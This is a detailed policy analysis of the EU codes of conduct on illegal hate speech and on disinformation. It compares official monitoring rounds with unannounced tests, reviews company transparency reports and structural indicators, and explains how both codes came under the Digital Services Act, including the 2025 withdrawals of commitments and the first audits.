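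Twitter's fall in speed, from 45% to 22%, is too large to be due to chance with about 63 notices. The share of notices it left unanswered also rose, from about 35% to 68%.

Some failures occurred whether or not the companies knew they were being monitored. In both periods, Instagram told several organisations that it would not review their ordinary reports because it was receiving too many. On TikTok, links to reported comments did not lead back to the comments. During the official round, a TikTok contact told the organisations that the company had fixed this, but they found the same fault weeks later.

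### Continuous monitoring in 2023 and 2024

The Commission cancelled the official rounds of 2023 and 2024 while it negotiated a revised code with the companies, and told Michalon that the revision was the reason. A representative of one monitoring organisation thought the Commission also wanted to avoid putting extra pressure on the companies during the talks. The Commission offered INACH the money for unannounced tests instead.

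INACH was already running SafeNet, an EU-funded project in which 21 partner organisations reported hate speech continuously from January 2023. SafeNet was not secret, and its partners met platform representatives in November 2023 and May 2024 to discuss the results, according to INACH's *D-2.5 SafeNet Final Report*. But a company could not improve its figures with six weeks of extra effort, because the monitoring lasted two years.

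By June 2024 the partners had analysed 13,876 notices. *D-2.4 Annual Report* (Koulidiati, 2024) records that platforms removed 4,158 of the reported posts or blocked them in one country. That is 30%, although the report gives the rate as 32.4%. Platforms responded to 34.4% of notices within 24 hours. In the last official round, they had removed 63.6% of the reported posts.

About 6% of the project's final total of 21,470 notices were for content that SafeNet's partners considered harmful but not illegal, which platforms had less reason to remove. Even if platforms removed none of it, they removed only about 32% of the rest.

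The two autumn tests produced similarly low removal rates for posts reported by ordinary users. In 2023, 20 organisations reported more than 2,000 posts, and removal rates ranged from 12% on YouTube to 52.5% on TikTok (INACH, 2023). A year later, YouTube removed 10.2% and every platform removed less than half, according to *Monitoring Report 2024* (Berecz and Hofacker, 2024). Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had improved since 2023.

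Facebook responded to 95% of ordinary notices in 2024, so its results avoid the problem of missing replies. It reviewed only 29.8% of notices within 24 hours and took up to a week over most of the others, clearly missing the code's central target for these notices. The slow reviews could reflect a general decline, since Facebook's official 24-hour rate had already fallen sharply by 2022, or they could mean that it worked faster when it was being officially tested. Nobody can separate these explanations, because there was no official round in 2023 or 2024.

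### How much of the difference was performance for the test?

The four tests that followed an official round offer the best evidence. The next table shows the change in each platform's removal rate, in percentage points, from the official round to the unannounced test. For the official round, it uses the Commission's overall figures for 2019 and 2020, figures for the same five countries for 2021, and figures for the 19 organisations for 2022.

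| Test | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +2 | −18 | +1 | +7 |
| 2020 | −12 | −51 | −6 | +42 |
| 2021 | +1 | −10 | +11 | −10 |
| 2022 | 0 | −55 | −4 | −1 |

If platforms in general had removed more hate speech to impress the monitors, most of these numbers would be clearly negative, but only YouTube's are negative in all four tests. If each result were a coin toss, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one of the four platforms falling every time, so the direction alone is weak evidence. The size of YouTube's falls in 2020 and 2022 is stronger evidence, though Instagram's 42-point rise in 2020, based on 49 notices, suggests that differences this large can have other causes.

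The choice of countries is one such cause. In one unannounced test by OpCode, another EU-funded project, platforms assessed 98% of reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but 2% in Romania, according to Michalon. An unannounced test covering five or nine countries can therefore differ from an EU-wide average even if no platform changes its behaviour. The choice of countries poorly explains YouTube's results in 2020, when organisations in five countries reported posts to it. Its highest removal rate in any of them was about 45%, far below its official average of 79.7%.

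The mix of posts also varied. In the 2020 test, 48 of the 49 Croatian cases were homophobic posts, at a time when Croatia was debating whether gay couples could become foster parents. In 2021, just over half of the unannounced sample concerned sexual orientation, because two of the five organisations specialised in LGBTQ+ rights. Organisations that had just spent six weeks on an official round may also have had fewer clear-cut cases left to report. None of the tests matched individual posts across the two periods, so this possibility remains even where the countries were the same.

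Seasonal variation is a less plausible explanation for YouTube, whose removals fell between late autumn and spring, between late autumn and winter, and twice within a single spring. Ordinary staffing changes could still have played a part. But if a company moved reviewers onto hate speech because it expected a monitoring round, that would be the behaviour the organisations suspected.

The evidence that a platform did better when it knew it was being tested is strongest for YouTube's removals. This does not prove that YouTube meant to mislead anyone, since it may simply have given special attention to notices from known organisations during official rounds. For Twitter, the evidence is strong on replies in 2020 and moderate on speed in 2022, but there is no consistent sign that it removed more during official rounds. Facebook replied to a smaller share of notices in the 2021 test than in the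 official round in the same countries (65.9% compared with 85.6%), but its removals hardly changed in three of the four tests. The evidence against Facebook is weak on speed and mostly absent on removals. Instagram's results do not support the suspicion that it did better in official rounds, and TikTok received too few notices in 2022 to justify a conclusion.

Some of the tests may also have missed a real effect. The tests in 2021 and 2022 began within days of an official round and involved some of the same organisations, so companies that could recognise official monitoring might have recognised these tests too. The Slovak organisation digiQ concealed its 2019 test more carefully, using several Facebook profiles unknown to the company and avoiding its trusted channel. A more convincing test would combine that secrecy with random dates throughout the year and similar posts in the same countries.

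## The EU disinformation code and the companies' own reports, 2018 to 2025

Promises about disinformation are harder for outsiders to test than promises about hate speech, because much disinformation is lawful. The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018) defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is created or spread for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The code says companies should not delete lawful content solely because people think it is false. Its signatories therefore promised to adopt policies, such as disclosing political adverts, and to report on their own progress.

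### The 2018 code and its missing reviewer

The major platforms and the advertising industry's associations drafted the code in a working group convened by the Commission. A separate Sounding Board of media, academic and civil society representatives advised them. In September 2018, the board concluded that the draft had no measurable objectives or enforcement tool and was "by no means self-regulation", as the European Court of Auditors later recorded. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising and industry associations signed the code the next month. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

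The code had 15 commitments in five areas: advertising revenue, political adverts, fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and support for researchers. The European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022) counts 21 because it includes the commitments on reporting and monitoring. Many of the commitments were loosely worded. For example, companies' disclosure of political adverts "could include" the sponsor's identity and the amount spent. Signatories chose which commitments to accept, and Twitter declined two, one on helping users judge doubtful news and one on giving authoritative information more prominence.

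The code contained no numbers under the heading of key performance indicators. It required an annual report, which "may include" details of the measures a company had taken. The signatories also promised to select an objective outside organisation to review these reports.

The signatories never appointed an independent reviewer. ERGA (2020), the group of national media regulators that helped the Commission monitor the code, called this a breach. The Court of Auditors offers a more charitable explanation, that the signatories had no common representative and struggled to agree on who should do the review. The code relied on the companies to set up its only independent check.

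### Reports before the 2019 European elections

Between January and May 2019, Facebook, Google and Twitter reported monthly on their efforts to protect the European Parliament elections, and the Commission published the reports. According to EUbusiness, the Commission said after the first reports that work was more advanced on fake accounts, political adverts and cutting off advertising revenue than in other areas.

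The clearest result was that the main platforms introduced public libraries of political adverts in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) records that advertisers paid Facebook around €31.5 million for about 444,000 political adverts shown in the EU between March and September 2019. People outside the company could not have produced these figures a year earlier.

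Other figures were larger but less useful. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2019, but the Commission said it could not evaluate precisely what such actions meant for the EU.

National regulators then tested the advert libraries. During Poland's parliamentary election in October 2019, the Polish regulator checked about 80 political adverts on Facebook and Google. It found several on YouTube that were marked as sponsored by parties but missing from Google's library. Twitter's library was unavailable for the two weeks before polling day. In Hungary, the regulator examined 816 Facebook adverts and found that some obviously political ones from non-political organisations were unlabelled and missing from the library. The British regulator found that Google relied on information from advertisers, which allowed one party's adverts to appear to come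 from a rival.

These checks show that the libraries were incomplete, but not by how much. To calculate the share of political adverts missing, the regulators needed a list of all adverts, political or not. ERGA asked for this through the Commission in May and October 2019, but the platforms supplied no additional data. ERGA also sent the platforms detailed questions about 13 countries and received mostly generic answers.

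### What the first reviews concluded

ERGA still considered the code an important step, but found that nobody could independently verify the companies' reports. It recommended moving to co-regulation with clear reporting duties and a formal backstop. National regulators could gain power from this change, but their failed requests for data support the recommendation.

The Commission had more reason to defend the code, so its criticisms carry more weight. It credited the code with making the platforms' policies more transparent, but found that companies applied the commitments inconsistently and lacked common definitions and useful indicators. The only sanction was expulsion, which required companies to be willing to "repudiate a peer". When the Commission presented the assessment in September 2020, Věra Jourová said it was time "to go beyond self-regulatory measures", according to EUbusiness.

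The Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had made platforms take a stance against disinformation without making them accountable. It objected mainly that companies reported only outputs, such as the number of adverts they had rejected. These numbers were "of limited use" because they had no baseline and the Commission had no way to check their accuracy.

The companies' reports on COVID-19 were hard to interpret. Google said it had blocked or removed more than 82.5 million adverts related to the pandemic in the first eight months of 2020, while Twitter said it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. The difference might reflect the size of their advertising businesses, their definitions or how hard they had looked. Facebook put warning screens on 4.1 million items in the EU in July 2020 and 4.6 million in August, which could mean it was catching more misinformation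 or that more was circulating. The Commission nevertheless said the reports generally gave "a good overview" of the platforms' actions.

### The 2022 rewrite

None of these reviews had changed the code by the time of the audit. In May 2021, five months after proposing the DSA, the Commission published guidance on strengthening the code. The signatories and a wider group of organisations then rewrote it, and 34 of them presented the new version on 16 June 2022.

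The new code was much more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 measures, by the European Commission's count. It also covered fact-checking more fully and set up a permanent task force, which the Commission chairs. But companies could still choose which commitments to make and leave by notifying the task force. The Commission said that the code met its expectations but that it did not endorse it.

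The companies had a new reason to sign the 2022 code, because *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) says that accepting all the relevant commitments should count as a possible way for a very large platform to reduce its risks under the proposed DSA. This makes it hard to tell whether the companies accepted more detail because they had learned from the first code or because a law was coming.

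The biggest change was to the reports. Signatories now had to describe how they met their commitments, for instance by explaining a policy and how they applied it. These descriptions were called qualitative reporting elements. Signatories also had to provide figures, called service-level indicators, where possible for each member state. The companies submitted their first reports under the new system in January 2023. Very large platforms then reported every six months and other signatories once a year, on a public website, the Transparency Centre.

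In 2018, companies promised policies to "disrupt advertising and monetization incentives" for behaviour such as misrepresenting who they are. Google then reported 314,288 actions against EU-based advertising accounts between September 2018 and August 2019 for breaking its policy on misrepresentation. The Commission cited this as evidence that companies were reducing the financial rewards for disinformation, but noted that some of the policies companies reported on covered ordinary commercial deception, such as unsupported claims about products. We therefore can't tell from the total how many of those accounts had anything to do with disinformation, or how many disinformation sites still earned money.

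The 2022 version addressed part of this problem. Companies promised to "defund the dissemination of Disinformation" and to report better data on how accurate and effective their controls are. A later outside test suggests that the controls remained weak. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners, found that 81% of eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly shared misinformation appeared to earn money from the platform in October 2025, compared with 90% of credible channels. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. A channel can earn money from accurate videos as well as false ones, so these rates do not prove that YouTube paid for particular falsehoods. But they come much closer than Google's count of actions to showing whether channels that spread misinformation still earn money.

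### Measuring disinformation itself

The Commission's 2020 assessment had proposed structural indicators, which would measure how much disinformation people encounter rather than what companies do about it. Under Commitment 41 of the new code, signatories promised to help develop them.

In September 2022, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed measuring six areas, including the prevalence of disinformation, its sources and audiences, and the money it earns. EDMO wanted figures for every member state. According to EDMO's timeline (2023), the working group had reached no agreement by December because the data that platforms offered could not support comparisons between platforms.

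Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn then hired a company called TrustLab to run a pilot. Because they allowed little time and money, the pilot covered only the prevalence and sources of disinformation in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, as EDMO explains in *The first pilot measurement of Structural Indicators published*.

TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023) searched each platform for keywords linked to disinformation and collected 6,155 posts. It found false or misleading information in 42.8% of the posts from Twitter, 31.3% of those from Facebook and 8.2% of those from YouTube. Twitter, which left the code during the study, had the highest share. The ranking does not follow the study's funding, since YouTube and Facebook's owner both helped to pay for it, and YouTube had the lowest share while Facebook had the second highest.

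A more serious limitation is that TrustLab measured "discoverability", the share of misleading posts a user finds when searching for sensitive topics. This share may be very different in an ordinary feed.

TrustLab (2024) repeated the exercise with France added and a sample three times as large. It found that platforms had taken no visible action, such as adding a label, on 95% of the posts it judged to contain misinformation. The platforms probably acted on more than 5% of such posts, since a search can't find the ones they had already removed. Still, a platform can report millions of labels and miss most of the misleading posts that users can find.

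EDMO's researchers continued to revise the indicators, and Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues (2024) published a second proposal in *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), produced outside the code's process, gave the first estimates of the prevalence of disinformation on several platforms. The European Media and Information Fund, which Google supports, paid for the project.

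Science Feedback and its partners searched six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for about 100 keywords in each language. The keywords covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and half of them were neutral terms. From millions of posts, the team drew 500 for each platform and country, giving a post with a million views 100 times the chance of selection of one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then classified the posts. The prevalence of misinformation is

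*P* = *M* / (*M* + *C* + *U*) × 100,

where *M* is the number of posts with false or misleading claims, *C* the number of credible posts and *U* the number that nobody could verify, such as opinions. Posts that were abusive, or that supported a misleading story without making a false claim, do not enter the formula.

| Platform | Misinformation, March–April 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
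| TikTok | about 20% | about 25% |
| Facebook | about 13% | about 15% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | about 11% | about 11% |
| YouTube | about 8% | about 12% |
| Instagram | about 8% | about 8% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | about 1% |

These percentages apply only to widely viewed posts on five contentious subjects, so they do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. TikTok ranks worst here and X falls in the middle, unlike in TrustLab's ranking. This difference suggests that the order depends heavily on whether researchers count what people search for or what they see.

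Science Feedback treats the similarity between its two sets of results as evidence that the method works. That is reasonable for the order of the platforms, which barely changed, but the increases need more caution. TikTok and YouTube had the largest increases and were also the two platforms that gave the researchers access to their data interfaces for the second measurement, so some of the apparent increase may come from a change in how the researchers collected posts.

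Two measurements six months apart also can't show whether the code has reduced disinformation, because nobody took comparable measurements before 2018 or 2022. Signatories planned to update the structural indicators twice a year. By March 2026 they had two TrustLab studies, neither of which measured prevalence in feeds, and Science Feedback's independent project, which had funding for 18 months. None of this work covered more than four of the EU's 27 member states.

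Access to data remains the main obstacle. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. No platform gave it non-public data, such as records of which accounts earn money.

### EDMO's evaluation of the companies' reports

EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, published in June 2025, was the first study to systematically combine the companies' reports with outside checks and expert opinion. It covered the reports for January to June 2024 and examined Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok on eight commitments about media literacy, tools for identifying disinformation, support for researchers and work with fact-checkers.

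EDMO's researchers evaluated compliance by rating how complete each report was and comparing its claims with public sources and colleagues' knowledge. To evaluate effectiveness, they surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025. The survey is weaker evidence than the compliance ratings because the experts were affiliated with EDMO or worked with it, and many were researchers or fact-checkers who wanted more support from the platforms. Meta also announced midway through the survey that it would end fact-checking in the United States, which may have influenced opinions about the company's work a year earlier.

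**Meta** described a large fact-checking network and labels for false posts, but gave almost no evidence of their effect beyond one figure on how often users cancelled a share and a few engagement statistics. It did not explain how it chose which researchers got access to its tools. The surveyed experts often found Meta's and Google's efforts superficial or symbolic.

Google had better-designed programmes. It tested its fact-checking panels by showing different versions to different users, and ran campaigns to warn people about false claims before they saw them. But it published little about how many people these programmes reached in each country or whether they worked.

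**TikTok** documented a wider range of national campaigns and reported how often people cancelled a share after seeing a warning. It also published how many researchers in each member state used its data tools, but researchers faced a complicated application process, and EDMO could not establish how useful the tools were.

**Microsoft** performed worst on all the commitments. It mentioned partnerships and campaigns but gave no figures on their reach or results, and it reported nothing meaningful on how it used fact-checks. EDMO said this result should be read alongside the particular risks of Microsoft's services.

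Science Feedback found the least misinformation on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the most on TikTok, which reported relatively well. The two studies cover different periods, and a professional network would probably attract less misinformation under any code. But the comparison shows that a regulator can't judge the scale of misinformation on a platform by the quality of the company's report.

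### Counting activity without defining success

In 2026, EU DisinfoLab complained that the code measures activity and has no benchmark, a criticism that applies to most of this record. It based the complaint on paragraph 37 of the Council of Europe's guidance note, which lists what successful codes have in common. All EU member states had approved the note months before they adopted the DSA, and EU DisinfoLab argues that they and the Commission then ignored it.

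By those criteria, the disinformation code does best on public reporting, which became more frequent and detailed after 2022. It does badly on independent checks, since the 2018 code never got the reviewer it called for and the 2022 code had no general audit until it came under the DSA in July 2025. It has no fixed targets or meaningful sanctions. The service-level indicators are a clear improvement, but companies report numbers for them without any standard for what would be good enough.

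Leaving out targets is defensible. Disinformation is hard to define and measure, as the conflicting results from TrustLab and Science Feedback show. A target for reducing it could also encourage companies to delete lawful posts, which the 2018 code warned against.

This defence is much weaker for advertising revenue, because a platform can stop sharing advertising money with a channel without deleting its content. EU DisinfoLab wants to know whether the code reduces the reach, revenue and influence of those who spread disinformation. For revenue, the signatories could have set a target for the share of repeat offenders that still earn money. Science Feedback's work shows that outsiders can estimate this share on at least two platforms.

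### The best case for the code

The code's supporters can point to changes that companies might not have made without it. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020) evaluated the code around the 2019 European elections and found that it had prompted progress on specific risks. Because the advert libraries existed, regulators could test them and their gaps became public. For the 2024 European elections, signatories also set up a rapid response system that connected platforms with fact-checkers and civil society organisations.

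The code can also cover services that the law does not. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* notes that WhatsApp and Messenger accepted commitments on misinformation in private messages, including limits on forwarding, although both services are in principle outside the DSA's scope. Democracy Reporting International joined the code in 2023 and says that working with platforms through the code has led them to make timely policy decisions. It has also been critical, documenting how the companies dropped about 31% of the measures they had accepted before the code came under the DSA.

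Its strongest example is data access. The DSA gives researchers who study systemic risks a right to request public data from the largest platforms. According to Democracy Reporting International, the companies' reports under the code were the only source of figures on how many applications they received, approved and rejected. The companies published these figures because the code's service-level indicator 26.2.1 covers the uptake, speed and acceptance of applications. Neither the platforms' audits nor their risk assessments under the DSA contained the same detail.

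This indicator is more useful than a count of deleted accounts because it includes both the number of applications received and the number approved, so a regulator can compare approval rates across platforms. The rate doesn't show whether approved researchers received usable data, and the companies still supply the figures themselves. But rejected researchers know they applied and were refused, so outsiders can check at least part of what a company reports.

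## How the two codes came under the Digital Services Act

The DSA left both codes in place and tied them to the yearly risk assessments and audits required of the largest platforms. Auditors now check the companies' voluntary commitments, and the Commission can use the auditors' findings as evidence in a legal case. The companies knew this was coming, and in January 2025, before the disinformation code gained its new status, they dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted under it.

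### The legal link, step by step

Article 34 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to assess the systemic risks of its service. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that these risks include harm to human rights and children as well as the spread of illegal content. In August 2026 the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, which brings it under the same rules.

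Illegal hate speech clearly counts as illegal content under the Act. Hermanns (2025) explains in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* that disinformation is mostly lawful, but that recital 104, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, identifies it as a risk to society and democracy.

Article 35 requires the company to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. One of the measures it lists is taking part in a code of conduct.

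Article 45 of the Digital Services Act requires a code of conduct to have clear objectives and performance indicators and to take account of the interests of everyone concerned. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, whose members are national regulators, each assess whether a code meets these conditions. The signatories of both codes asked for this assessment. The hate speech code passed on 20 January 2025. The disinformation code passed on 13 February, with effect from 1 July.

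Article 37 adds a yearly audit of the company's legal duties and the code commitments it has accepted. The company hires and pays the auditor, who gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion on each duty and commitment. The company then has a month to respond to any recommendations.

Suppose a platform identifies hate speech as a risk and cites the hate speech code as one of its measures to reduce it. If an auditor finds that the platform handles notices too slowly, the Commission can't fine it for breaking the code, but can use the finding to argue that the platform has failed to reduce the risk. That failure would breach Article 35 of the DSA, and fines for breaching the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

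Recital 104 also puts some pressure on companies to join. If a company refuses an invitation to join a code without properly explaining why, the Commission may consider the refusal when deciding whether the company has broken the law. Democracy Reporting International treats an unexplained refusal as itself a potential violation, and thinks a company outside a code must show that its own measures work at least as well. This reading may be too strong, because a recital helps interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

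Companies can still decide whether to join and when to leave. The European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025) states that taking part in a code is no basis for presuming that a company complies with the DSA.

This combination gives companies a reason to promise less, because each commitment gives auditors more to test and no number of commitments is guaranteed to satisfy the Commission.

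### What companies dropped in January 2025

On 22 January 2025 the Commission published the lists of measures that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were willing to accept under the future disinformation code. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the lists from 2022. It counted 132 available measures, made up of the official 128 and four commitments that have no measures of their own. Across 11 services, the average number accepted fell from 76.8 to 52.8.

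| Part of the code | Average accepted, 2022 | Average accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising revenue | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
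| All measures | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The row on running and monitoring the code combines its chapters on monitoring, the Transparency Centre and the task force. Excluding those chapters, the average number of measures a service accepted fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. The overall cut of 31% therefore understates how much companies withdrew from work on disinformation itself. By 2025, more than half of the measures an average service accepted were about administering the code.

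The cuts also varied a lot between companies. Microsoft went from 223 measures to 101 across LinkedIn, Bing Search and Microsoft Advertising, which accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. Without Microsoft, the total fell by about 23%. TikTok went from 114 measures to 72, Facebook from 112 to 96, and WhatsApp from 33 to 30.

LinkedIn said that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. But its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election-related risks, including misinformation, "high", and had named work with outside fact-checkers as one way it reduced them. Google said the measures were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its search engine and YouTube. It said it had other tools for helping users judge information, but its list of commitments did not include those tools.

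The political advertising cuts are easier to defend. Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from the whole political advertising chapter, saying they ban political adverts, and its measures make up over a fifth of the average reduction. But a company still has to decide which adverts are political to enforce a ban. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing its enforcement figures.

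Every platform also dropped the promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking data. The DSA has its own procedure for vetting researchers, which may make a separate body less necessary, but the detailed rules for that procedure came into force only on 29 October 2025, nine months after the platforms withdrew.

LinkedIn's explanation for dropping its commitments on media literacy and safe design is the best evidence that the coming audits caused some of the cuts. The company cited "auditing challenges" and said that terms such as "critical thinking" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code's reporting requirements make its commitments easier to audit than the broad duties in the DSA. Both points have some merit, since a phrase like "safe design practices" is hard to test even when a company must report figures about it.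 But LinkedIn could have asked for a clearer definition, and Microsoft Advertising also withdrew from measures that were not vague, including one that let outside auditors verify its reports.

Politics probably played a part too. Meta had announced the end of its US fact-checking two weeks before the lists appeared. It kept nearly all its fact-checking measures in the EU but said it would keep assessing whether they should apply to Facebook and Instagram.

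TikTok made its remaining promises to fact-checkers conditional on other signatories with similar services keeping theirs. Such a condition can discourage companies from quitting, because none of them can save money by leaving while the others keep paying. It can also lead one withdrawal to cause others. If Meta used the exit it had reserved, TikTok would be free to follow.

Some of the abandoned promises may have meant little in practice. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members can earn money from platforms' fact-checking programmes, examined the companies' reports for late 2024. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), it complained that some platforms had ignored commitments for years and were now formally dropping them while still presenting themselves as signatories. A shorter list of promises would be an improvement if companies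 kept them, but they made the deepest cuts to commitments to work with outsiders who might criticise them.

The Commission and the Board approved the code three weeks after the reduced lists appeared. By then, the average service had accepted 40% of the code's measures. The Commission wrote in *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) that "full adherence" to the code might count as a suitable way to reduce risk.

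### The revised hate speech code

The hate speech code, by contrast, became longer and more exact. Under the January 2025 version, signatories must review at least 50% of notices within 24 hours and use their "best efforts" to reach 67%. The firm target did not change, since the 2016 code had already set it at "the majority". The 67% target is close to the 64.4% that platforms achieved in 2022.

In *Something Old, Something New*, Mor and Shany argue that the target should be close to 100%, with room for justified exceptions. They point out that the largest platforms have ample resources, that the target covers only reported content and that the review rate had already reached 90% in 2020. Their argument is strong when the target measures speed of review, because a platform can review a post quickly and still decide to leave it up.

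The revised target is also narrower than the old one. The 2016 promise covered valid notices in general, while the new one covers notices from "monitoring reporters", the organisations that take part in the yearly test. According to the European Board for Digital Services, their role is mainly linked to that test, which lasts six weeks at most, so the code's best-known promise now applies mainly during the test. Notices from everyone else have no numerical deadline, but the DSA requires platforms to handle them in a timely way and to give priority to those from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise.

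The platforms also have a say in who tests them. The Commission and the signatories both approve the monitoring reporters, but Mor and Shany note that the signatories make the final decision and that the selection process is confidential. The code's stated reason for the confidentiality is to protect the process and let companies share sensitive information with the Commission.

The Commission calls the monitoring exercise "mystery shopping", although the platforms have approved the organisations that act as monitoring reporters. A reporter can be suspended if platforms dispute many of its notices or if it makes many errors. Some rule like this is reasonable, since careless reporting spoils the results, but it also gives organisations a reason to avoid borderline cases, where a platform's judgment matters most.

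In other respects, the new version fills gaps in the old one. Companies now report on their moderators' training and languages, on how automated and human review interact, and on users' appeals and restored posts. The figures on appeals and restored posts could reveal wrongful removals, which the earlier rounds did not cover, but the code sets no target for them.

### The first results, and the notices that did not count

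The first round under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025, and the Commission published the results on 10 April 2026. *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) gives the totals. Forty-one organisations from 24 member states sent 3,356 notices. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content, so on average they met the 50% target but missed the 67% one.

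Both rates are lower than in 2022, but the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against the comparison because the method had changed significantly. The warning is sensible. But the method changed just as the code gained legal weight, so nobody can use the Commission's figures to tell whether platforms handled hate speech better or worse afterwards.

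Only five of the 12 signatories, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, received relevant notices. Microsoft again went untested.

The new method excludes notices from the rates if the platform and the organisation still disagree about whether the content is illegal, or if the notices count as errors. According to the Commission, every tested platform except X considered that a significant share of its notices fell into these groups. Many of the errors seem to have come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel.

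TikTok's results show how much this can matter. It received 362 notices, but 121 of them, a third, were not counted. Only 13 notices were disputed, so at least 108 must have been excluded for other reasons, presumably as errors. The two sides settled four of the disputes. TikTok reviewed about 90% of the remaining 241 notices within 24 hours. It removed 83.8% of the content that organisations reported through designated channels and 67.7% of what they reported through ordinary ones.

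If TikTok had reviewed none of the excluded notices within 24 hours, its 24-hour rate would drop to about 60%. Even in that worst case, it would meet the 50% target, though not the 67% one. It is harder to say who was at fault for the misdirected notices. When expert organisations often choose the wrong form, ordinary users probably do too, and a measure that excludes misdirected notices can't show whether the reporting system is confusing.

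INACH coordinated many of the organisations in the same exercise and published its own figures, based on more than 2,000 cases. The table gives these figures as percentages, and the last two columns show how quickly platforms responded and how often they didn't respond.

| Platform | Removed, ordinary notices | Removed, trusted channels | Response within 24 hours | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
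| Facebook | 60.4 | 35.5 | 72.3 | 4.9 |
| Instagram | 39.2 | 17.4 | 82.2 | 13.4 |
| TikTok | 61.6 | 66.7 | 76.9 | 18.5 |
| X | 53 | 52.6 | 55.0 | 40.8 |
| YouTube | 26.9 | – | 19.9 | 74.1 |

Instagram's 82.2% appears to leave out notices that it never answered. Including them would lower it to about 71%.

The two sets of figures differ most on YouTube. The Commission concluded that the platforms involved had kept their commitment to review the majority of notices within 24 hours, but INACH recorded a response within 24 hours for only one in five of its notices to YouTube.

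Both figures could be accurate. INACH measured responses, and YouTube responded to 25.9% of ordinary notices and removed 26.9% of the content, which suggests that it replied mainly when it removed something. If YouTube had reviewed all the unanswered notices within a day and rejected them without replying, it would have reviewed about 94% of notices within a day. Excluding errors and disputed cases could also have raised the official figure. The Commission's statement that platforms "overall" provided systematic feedback is harder to reconcile with YouTube's failure to answer three-quarters of these notices.

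INACH found that Meta's services removed content reported through trusted channels less often than content reported through ordinary ones, the reverse of 2022, perhaps because organisations used the trusted channels for harder cases. INACH also found that platforms sometimes blocked a post in one country or made it less visible instead of deleting it. In Malta, platforms removed nothing in Maltese, even when the reporting organisation supplied translations.

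Facebook's 24-hour rate was 72.3% in this official round, compared with 29.8% in the unannounced test a year earlier. It responded to about 95% of ordinary notices both times, so missing replies can't explain the difference. Facebook may have worked faster because it knew about the test, a long-standing suspicion about platforms, or because legal recognition in January 2025 made it take the code more seriously. The figures fit both explanations equally well, and an unannounced test in 2026 would help to separate them.

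The DSA also lets users take disputes over content to independent bodies, which provides a check that does not depend on the code or its schedule. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. The centre concluded that platforms were systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules, according to Davies (2026). Its cases do not represent moderation as a whole, because people who appeal are already unhappy with a decision, but the platforms do not control who complains or when.

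### The first audits of code commitments

The accounting firm EY audited YouTube's commitments under the hate speech code for the period from 20 January to 31 May 2025. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) sets out the findings. EY gave a negative opinion on the commitment to review notices promptly, because YouTube took too long to decide on two notices from trusted flaggers. EY also found that one of the menus for reporting hate speech did not work for some users, though they could use a web form instead.

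Two late notices may seem a small reason for a negative opinion, and Google objects that the audit rules can't distinguish an isolated event from a systemic failure. Google has a point, because one negative finding on a legal duty makes the whole opinion on a service negative. But EY judged the delay against YouTube's internal benchmark for trusted flaggers, so the standard was partly the company's own. YouTube said it had improved the process in March 2025, but EY did not test the improvement.

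EY's audit was the first legal check of the hate speech code, but it did not cover the code's central promise, the 24-hour target. The target was one of several commitments outside the audit's scope, probably because the first monitoring round under the revised code did not start until that November.

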